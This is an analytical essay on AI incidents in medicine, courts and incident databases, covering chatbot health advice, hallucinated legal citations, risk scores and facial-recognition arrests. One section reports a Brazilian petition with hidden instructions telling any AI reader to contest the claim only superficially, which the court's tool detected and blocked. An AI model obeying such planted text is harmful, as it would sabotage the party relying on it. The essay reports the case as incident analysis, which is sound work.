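Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before or instead of seeing a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of how well this works. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

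Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and did no better than the control group at either task. Participants often left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. When two people described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

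The trial used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and current ones are much better. But the older models could already give the right answer in most cases, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, though asking better questions might have. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test with 5,000 conversations and grading criteria written by 262 doctors, gives models credit for asking for missing information. It still grades only what the model writes, whereas Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded from the model's answers.

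The trial recorded no harm because its participants weren't really ill, but a 2025 case report describes a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. He had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had advised. His injury is level 2. Under the convention for technology companies whose products do part of an institution's work, it goes under (a), though a strict coder could choose (d) because no hospital or doctor was involved in the advice.

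Some of the gravest allegations concern people who were not asking for medical advice in the usual sense. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 has 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. One concerns a web developer in Montreal who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene. If the chatbot contributed, the death is level 3. It would go under (a) if talking to a distressed person counts as treatment, and under (d) if it doesn't. Choosing (d) is more cautious, because people also confide in friends, who are not part of health care.

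### How much depends on payment

| Case | Level | Payment kept separate | Payment counted as care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | Harm not measured | (a) | (a) |
| Cost used to measure need | 2 to 4 | (a), possibly (c) | (a) |
| nH Predict | Probably 3, if the allegations are true | (c), possibly (a) or (d) | (a) |
| TruDi | 2, if the AI contributed | (a) | (a) |
| Bromide poisoning | 2, if the advice contributed | (a), possibly (d) | (a), possibly (d) |
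| Suicide in Montreal | 3, if the chatbot contributed | (d), possibly (a) | (d), possibly (a) |

If payment is separate from care, nH Predict is the best candidate for a severe case against the claim. Whether any case within the core function is as severe depends mostly on how one rates the algorithm that used cost to measure need. Because so many ratings depend on unproven allegations, health care neither clearly supports nor refutes the claim.

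If paying for care counts as care, nH Predict falls within the core function and nothing in the table contradicts the claim. But the table would then barely support the claim either. Private Medicare plans made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for care in 2023. If AI handled many of those decisions and all its mistakes counted as core failures, the core function's share of all incidents would approach 100%, so the lift could hardly rise above 1.

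The label matters less to someone trying to prevent harm. Hospital teams tended to overlook the failure "the patient does not get the treatment", but an analyst who started from it could find an insurer's refusal without deciding whether payment is part of care. Starting from the specific prediction of a missed disease would not have led the analyst to nH Predict or to the biased selection of patients. None of these cases involves the attacks on hospitals that the capability-based method predicted.

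### Better screening for breast cancer

Some of the best evidence that AI helps also comes from diagnosing and treating patients. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had their mammograms read with AI support and half had theirs read by two radiologists without it. In the AI group, the AI gave each scan a risk score, and usually one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones.

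*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. At those rates, screening with AI would detect the cancer in 67 more of every 1,000 women with breast cancer. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read when they used AI.

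The trial has not shown that fewer women die when AI is used. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused illness. The trial tested one system in an organised screening programme, so its result is weak evidence about the many AI devices that nobody has tested in this way.

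Incident records can't capture this kind of benefit. An AI incident database may include a tumour that AI-supported screening missed, but it won't include one that two radiologists missed and AI would have caught. A function could therefore account for most of the severe AI incidents even if AI made it safer overall, as may be happening with driverless cars.

Even if the claim is true, a hospital that kept AI out of diagnosis because the worst incidents happened there could end up missing more cancers. To decide whether to use a tool, the hospital would need to know how patients fare with and without it. The Swedish trial made that comparison for cancer detection, but the published tests of Epic's model mostly measured how well it predicted sepsis, not whether patients did better because of it.

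## Courts: finding facts and applying the law

Courts give written reasons for their decisions, so their AI errors leave a fuller record than those of banks or insurers. The function-based method predicts that a judge will rely on invented law or false evidence supplied by AI. The capability-based method predicts that someone will submit an AI-made recording or document as genuine evidence. Invented law has been common but has seldom caused severe harm. Some people have gone to jail after AI errors, but most of the known cases began with the police.

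### Invented cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected court cases involving AI hallucinations since April 2025. His database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a case normally qualifies only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The database therefore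 omits fake citations that nobody notices or that a judge ignores without comment.

Charlotin doesn't consider the problem a major one, and American courts do receive tens of millions of new cases a year. The problem also seems to be getting less common, with 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the apparent decline mostly to better AI tools.

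Part of that fall may be due to delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total at the end of 2025 as 712. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944, so Charlotin found about a quarter of the cases from 2025 and earlier only after 2025 had ended. Cases from the latest quarters have had the least time to be found.

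Other mistakes may also be replacing the invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client could have won, dropped good arguments or relied on rulings that a court had since set aside. All the cited cases were real, so a quick search for them would not have exposed these mistakes.

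### Who makes the errors

Most of the people caught have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. People without a lawyer are the least able to check what a chatbot tells them, because they usually cannot search commercial legal databases and many don't know that AI can invent a case (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

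In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. But small practices dominate the American legal profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

Large firms make the same mistakes. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with around three dozen errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Some of the errors were clerical and unrelated to AI. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm had policies and compulsory training on AI, but that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.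 Atherton's list includes Boies Schiller for a 2025 brief that allegedly cited a nonexistent case.

AI tools built for lawyers are more reliable than general-purpose models, but their answers still need checking. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave invented or unsupported answers to 17 to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. Those tests used older models, so current rates may be much lower.

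The best-documented failure of such a tool is in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris was appealing against his prison sentence for drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the research service Westlaw, and then spent six hours adding to its draft. The judges became suspicious because the brief's file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a penalty in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it.

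The court refused to pay the lawyer, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client, Farris, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though such figures can include the other side's legal fees. Only 116 entries recorded a professional sanction. Judges tend to be harsher when lawyers hide what happened. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, but said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised.

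These cases go under (a). Most are level 1 on the MIT FutureTech scale, and a $110,000 bill is level 2.

### When the judge makes the mistake

In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who were not in the record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The same month, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case. The decision contained false quotations and described claims in earlier cases as having survived when courts had dismissed them.

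Both judges blamed junior staff and a missed review. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. In the New Jersey case, an intern had broken the judge's rules by using ChatGPT for research, according to Neals (2025). Each judge normally had several people check a draft, including its citations, but each court published an early draft that had skipped those checks.

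When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side has a reason to challenge it, and the judge can disregard it. When a judge's order contains such an error, the order binds the parties as soon as it takes effect, and the losing side has to find the error and persuade the judge or a higher court to undo it. Someone without a lawyer may be unable to do either. Other courts may also rely on the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how the text of an invented case entered two legal research databases after a court opinion reproduced it. The databases' owners later removed the text and added disclaimers.

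In both American cases, the defendants noticed the errors, within three days in Mississippi and within about three weeks in New Jersey. Opponents may become less likely to catch such errors as AI spreads. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue.

As a further consequence of the Mississippi case, an appeals court cancelled a later injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law and ordered a change of judge on 22 October 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

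False citations in an Indian case went undetected for much longer. In August 2024 a company tribunal opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loans. The tribunal's order relied on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the order attributed passages to the other three that nobody could find in the real judgments. The bank said its lawyers had not cited the precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated the six case names and upheld the order.

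In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India set both decisions aside on 2 July, 22 months after the first. It ruled that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not affect the result.

A good argument for this strict rule is that nobody can measure how far a false precedent influenced a judge. But the rule also meant that the bank had to start again and both sides lost nearly two years, even though the tribunals had found that the company owed the money and had not paid. The Supreme Court expressed no view on whether those findings were right. If the delay cost the two sides more than $1 million, the case would be level 3, but nobody has published an estimate.

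### Instructions hidden in a petition

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, ruled on a claim for unpaid wages and other benefits worth about 840,000 reais. The worker's lawyers had hidden text in the petition instructing any AI system that read it to contest the claim only superficially and to leave the documents unchallenged. Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian labour courts use, detected the hidden text, blocked it and warned the user. The judge examined the text before acting, according to the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026).

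The wording suggests that the lawyers may have been targeting an AI used by the defendant rather than the court, since it is defendants who contest claims, and a defendant's lawyer might well ask a chatbot to draft a reply. The employer never replied, and the court upheld part of the claim, as OAB-MT, a regional Brazilian bar association, explains. The court also punished the lawyers. The bar in another Brazilian state, Rondônia, has since suspended a lawyer while it investigates similar conduct, Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports.

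The report that Galileu succeeded comes from the court that developed it, and an attack that fooled the tool would probably have gone unreported. The coding rules also have a gap here. Lawyers count as insiders, which suggests (a), but Galileu worked and the lawyers were the attackers, so (b) fits better. The case is a core case at level 1 under either code.

### Risk scores and two kinds of fairness

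Many American courts use software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. COMPAS, one of the best known, scores defendants from 1 to 10. Its maker, then called Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as it was not the deciding factor. This compromise is uneasy because courts have to give reasons, and neither the judge nor the defendant can see how the software weighed the facts.

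The same year, the news organisation ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of the defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a high score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Of those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

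Both descriptions were accurate. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both ideas of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. An invented example with 100 defendants in each group shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
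| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Chance of reoffending if rated high risk | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of reoffending if rated low risk | 20% | 20% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score is equally calibrated, meaning that each rating carries the same risk in both groups. But a person who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get the high rating in group A as in the other group. More people in group A reoffend, so the software has to rate a larger share of that group as high risk to keep the 60% and 20% figures accurate in both groups. That larger share includes more people who would not reoffend.

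Chouldechova's formula makes the connection exact. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Precision is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 60%, and for group B it gives 30/70 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.5 = 14%. If two groups have the same precision but different values of *p*, at least one of their error rates must differ.

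Suppose a designer equalises the errors instead, so that the score gives a high-risk rating to 80% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in each group. Group A then has 50 people rated high-risk, of whom 40 reoffend (80%). Group B has 38, of whom 24 reoffend (63%). A judge who treated a high-risk rating the same way in both groups would be too harsh on group B.

The mathematics doesn't determine which kind of fairness a court should prefer. Someone in jail who would never have reoffended will care about the false positive rate, while a judge needs a rating with a stable meaning. The data also record new arrests or charges, not new crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often. Similarly, in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, medical costs made Black patients appear healthier than they were.

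### What judges do with the scores

A biased risk score harms defendants only if it changes decisions, and judges have often ignored such scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, which made pretrial risk scores compulsory in 2011. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

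Scores affected sentencing more in Virginia, which Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were often lenient towards young defendants, whom the software rated as risky partly because of their age. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so the judges may have been pursuing a goal that the software left out, not making a mistake.

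That possibility matters for studies that favour algorithms. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated from New York data that following an algorithm could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. The estimate came from a simulation and assumes that judges should care mainly about the risk the algorithm predicts.

Bail and sentencing are part of applying the law, so harm from risk scores goes under (a). Detaining thousands of people for longer could reach level 2 or 3 for violations of rights. But no study has established how many people spent longer in jail because of a score than they would have under a judge's unaided guess, which may be just as biased.

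### The wrong face

A false facial-recognition match can put an innocent person in jail within days. Police give the software a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and it searches a large collection of photographs for similar faces. Suppose the collection has 10 million people and the software wrongly matches one in a million. It will return about 10 innocent people for each search, even if the culprit isn't in the collection. (These numbers are invented.)

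A photo line-up can make a mistaken match look correct. Detectives may include the matched person's photo and ask a witness to choose. The software picked that person because they resemble the culprit, so the witness is likely to see the resemblance too. The police then appear to have two independent pieces of evidence, but the witness's choice depends on the software's match.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software matched his old driving licence photo to blurred video of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. The city later paid $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches, often after police skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi.

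Atherton records that a Tennessee woman reportedly spent months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota, the longest detention among the recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Other entries cover the arrests of Kimberlee Williams by Maryland police in 2021 and of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, in 2024.

The AI identified suspects for the police, who are not among the five institutions, so these arrests go under (d). A coder could still argue for (a) where a judge approved the warrant or kept the person in jail, because checking the evidence is the court's job. But the judge may see only a detective's summary and may not learn that the identification began with software.

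### Do the severe harms start upstream?

| Case | Code | Level | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations in filings | (a) | 1, occasionally 2 | Function-based |
| Withdrawn American orders | (a) | 1 | Function-based |
| Indian tribunal | (a) | 1, or higher if the delay was costly | Function-based |
| Hidden instructions in Brazil | (b), possibly (a) | 1 | Neither |
| Risk scores | (a) | Possibly 2 to 3, not measured | Neither |
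| Facial-recognition arrests | (d), possibly (a) | Unclear | Function-based, in part |

Courts do show many minor failures in their core functions, and the clearest harms to individuals began earlier, with the police. One exception, also listed by Atherton, is a Florida woman who reportedly went to jail in 2024 after a former boyfriend gave the authorities an allegedly AI-made screenshot of text messages as evidence that she had broken her bail conditions. This was an attack on fact-finding itself, which falls under (b), and both methods predicted it. Another exception is risk scores, which are used within the court and could have affected far more people than all the known false matches.

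The severity scale makes the comparison harder because it has no obvious place for one wrongly jailed person. A strict coder would rate months of wrongful imprisonment at level 1, the same as a brief with a fake citation, which few people would accept. If months in jail count as severe, the Tennessee case is severe, and whether it supports the claim depends on the choice between (d) and (a).

Charlotin's database collects only failures in courts' core functions, and nobody keeps a similar list for record-keeping or scheduling, so it can't be used to compare the two. Failures in those other functions can also do serious damage. Hackers broke into the American federal courts' filing system in 2025, though there is no public sign that AI helped them.

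Britain's Post Office scandal shows how much harm an upstream error can cause. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. The software was faulty, but the courts generally presumed that computers worked properly unless someone showed otherwise. A public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Horizon was not AI, but AI evidence could fail in the same way if judges trusted it as readily.

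Police can also use AI to write evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes an officer who asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned this but left the four-year sentence in place.

The function-based prediction covered both invented law and false evidence, so it is the better guide to courts. An analyst would still have to trace the evidence back to whoever produced it. Detroit's rule against arresting people on a facial recognition match alone applies at that earlier stage, before a judge has to decide whether to believe the police.

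## What incident databases and expert surveys show across sectors

Most of the cases described so far are famous, and famous cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Incident databases hold thousands more, many of which never made national news. Researchers could easily calculate a lift for hospitals or banks if the databases recorded whether each incident damaged a core or a supporting function. No database appears to record this, so researchers have to rely on labels designed for other purposes.

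### Three ways of collecting incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who send in links, mostly to news articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Human editors had grouped the submissions by event into 1,460 incidents.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. To decide whether AI played a large enough part, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A dangerous robot that stops because a worker cuts the power is a near miss, but one that detects its own odd movement and shuts down usually isn't. Editors can make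 exceptions. For example, the database includes the hidden instructions that Galileu blocked in Brazil, although Galileu's own safeguard worked. Entries record public allegations, and the editors don't try to settle whether they are true.

The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event is likely to become a new entry, and a three-year lawsuit could appear many times. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, and found that some entries were really articles about general trends.

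The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Like the AI Incident Database, it takes submissions from the public, which editors review, and draws mainly on news and trade media (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. Researchers who combine the databases must therefore use their own. Allmendinger and colleagues removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed, and merged duplicates. Even so, 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents (68%) came only from the OECD monitor, so any percentage based on the combined set depends heavily on how one news service groups its articles.

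### Sectors without functions

*Why We Need to Know More* (2022) shows that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository both have a field for the sector. The OECD monitor records the industry, the type of harm, its severity and who it affected. But the databases differ so much in structure and detail that comparing sectors is difficult, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

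The most careful sector labels come from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, where two annotators independently classified each incident in a subset of the AI Incident Database. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how many incidents were in each sector and how many of those met CSET's definition of AI harm. The table covers the sectors closest to the five institutions.

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition of harm | Share |
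|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Human health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 | 57% |

Courts have no category of their own, so an annotator might put a legal brief that cites invented cases under professional services, public administration or law enforcement. The "information and communication" category is also much broader than the news media.

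The last column gives the share of each sector's incidents that met CSET's definition, so law enforcement's place at the top doesn't mean its incidents were the most severe. The definition has four conditions: someone or something suffered, there was a harmful event or issue, it can be linked directly to the behaviour of a system, and that system was AI. Both a bruise and a death can meet these conditions. An incident can fail to meet them because the link to AI was weak or because nobody could identify a victim. A study that found an inaccurate sepsis model but traced no injury to it would probably not qualify, however many patients the model had missed. The number of incidents is also small. If three more of the health incidents had met the definition, that sector's share would have been 67% instead of 47%.

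The table also doesn't show whether a sector's incidents cluster in one activity. The 15 health incidents could all concern diagnosis or all concern billing, with the same total. A large total may just mean that a sector uses a lot of AI or that journalists watch it closely. The subset is also a small part of the database, with only 268 labels across all sectors.

### More misuse, fewer malfunctions

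MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers the whole AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which contained 1,498 incidents.

| Main risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
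| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

According to MIT, the share of incidents that someone caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Around half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

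Listing a system's capabilities can reveal misuse that a function-based analysis overlooks. Someone who lists what a voice generator can do will soon think of a fake call from a relative, while a function-based analyst who forgets to add attackers will miss the largest group in the table. But very few of the 567 incidents can have come anywhere near the laboratories' thresholds for severe harm, so the capability-based method as laboratories use it would also have missed most of them.

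The 314 system failures are the kind of incident that function-based analysts look for. Their share of incidents has fallen, but their number may not have. Suppose a database records 60 failures and 40 deliberate misuses one year, then 60 failures and 140 misuses the next. The share of failures drops from 60% to 30%, although the number of failures is the same.

The tracker's categories also don't match the four letters used for the five institutions. A deepfake scam that empties someone's savings account and a fake nude image of a classmate are both the work of malicious actors. But only the scam would support the claim, because it probably goes under (b), an attack on a core function, while the image probably goes under (d), harm outside the institution.

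Incidents involving children suggest that both methods could lead institutions to look for risks in the wrong place. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 such incidents from the three databases. Harm was associated with misuse, poor governance and the setting of use more often than with defects in the model. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues consider the model's error ordinary. It became serious because the procedure sent armed police without a person first checking the alarm. Security is a supporting function for a school, so a plan that protected only teaching would not have covered this failure.

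The coding was less reliable than the researchers wanted. Two people labelled a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on what had failed was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is usually the minimum researchers want. They disagreed most where categories overlap, such as improper and malicious use. Anyone who tries to separate core from supporting functions can expect similar disagreement.

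### Labels from a language model

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet assigned the tracker's labels in two steps. The model first read all the reports on an incident, summarised them, listed the harms and chose the type of risk. It then rated the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first step. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original articles had led the model to misclassify incidents. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision, so that a person could check where it went wrong.

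Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Disagreement was more common for harms such as damage to democratic norms, where the scale uses words instead of numbers. The tool has since improved, and it now agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, according to MIT.

Even a small error rate matters when severe incidents are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypothetical incidents are severe, and the tool correctly rates all 50 as severe but also gives that rating to 5% of the others. That adds about 48 false cases, so nearly half the incidents rated severe would be errors. If the false cases mostly involved core functions, the lift would be too high.

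The ratings are mostly low. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 are rated 5. Even 10 seems like a lot, because level 5 on the MIT FutureTech scale starts at $100 billion. The tracker may use a lower threshold, or some of the ratings may be wrong.

Despite these problems, the tracker comes closest of any source to having the data needed to test the claim. It already has a severity rating for every incident and lacks only a label for the function. Mylius designed the tool partly so that researchers could reclassify old incidents under new categories, so adding the four letters would be fairly easy. It would be harder to get people to agree on a sample of cases for checking the model.

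### What the experts expect

In the survey that supplied the severity scale, 272 experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to 24 AI risks, from 1 (not vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). They answered in three rounds, and between rounds they saw one another's reasons and could change their answers.

The surveyed experts rated information and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, with finance close behind. In finance, they were most worried about fraud and scams, security flaws in AI systems, and failures of those systems. Any of these could stop a bank from holding and moving money safely, so their concerns fit the claim about core functions.

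In health care, by contrast, the experts gave a median rating of 4 to loss of privacy, to discrimination, and to overreliance and unsafe use. Overreliance threatens the core function, because it includes a doctor accepting a wrong diagnosis. Loss of privacy affects a supporting function, keeping records private. Discrimination could affect either, depending on whether the AI selects patients for treatment or sets their bills. Because all three risks have the same median, the ratings don't show that the experts consider the core of health care more vulnerable than the rest.

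Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts named their top concerns. The low severity ranking also fits poorly with the function-based method, whose main prediction for hospitals is a form of overreliance, in which the AI is wrong and the clinician accepts its answer. However, the ranking concerns harm to the whole world, so overreliance could be the worst AI risk inside a hospital and still rank far below AI-designed weapons.

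The ratings measure how worried the experts were, not how many incidents have happened or will happen. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, by late 2030 if organisations took no extra precautions. Incident records cannot yet confirm or refute that. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other people do. Research on long-range forecasting has also found that specialists often consider extreme outcomes more likely than skilled forecasters do. Small differences in the severity ranking mean little, since the average ratings of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49.

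### Company filings as a test of foresight

Checking predictions requires a dated list of risks and a separate record of what happened afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues found such lists in the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These reports must include any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study covers 18,229 filings from 328 companies that developed or used AI involved in at least one incident.

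Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For each incident, they then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next report. They could make both comparisons for 1,901 incidents. The company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 852 of these (45%) and disclosed it neither before nor after in 950 (50%).

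Technology companies' filings had disclosed the risk beforehand in 62% of system failures, but in only 1% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democracy. None of the 65 incidents that harmed the information ecosystem matched a disclosed risk, so the filings would not have helped anyone foresee harm to the core function of news media. One of these incidents was the change to Google's search results that cut traffic to Turkish news outlets.

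A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year and recounted the matches, repeating this 1,000 times. The average match rate after shuffling was 54% for system failures and 29% for harms to society. The filings did far worse than chance on harms to society and only slightly better than chance on system failures. The system failure result is weaker evidence against the filings than it seems, because shuffling changes nothing at a company whose incidents are all of one type.

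Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents when they provided the AI system, 38% when they both provided and used it, and 24% when they only used it. Hospitals, banks and courts often use AI that someone else built. The low rate among companies that only used AI might mean that they rarely think about how it could fail, or that they cover such failures with a general warning about faulty products.

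The filings are an imperfect record of what companies foresee because companies write them for investors. A company may foresee a harm but leave it out because other people will bear the losses. Fraud is a likely example. Platforms that carry deepfake advertisements seldom have to compensate the victims, and in 42% of fraud incidents, companies never disclosed the risk type.

The matching was also generous, since a vague sentence about AI making mistakes could count as a prediction. A company that listed all 24 risk types every year would get a perfect score even if it had learned nothing. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may be due more to longer lists than to better foresight. Only about 1% of incidents led a company to add details of that incident's technology, product or harm to its filings.

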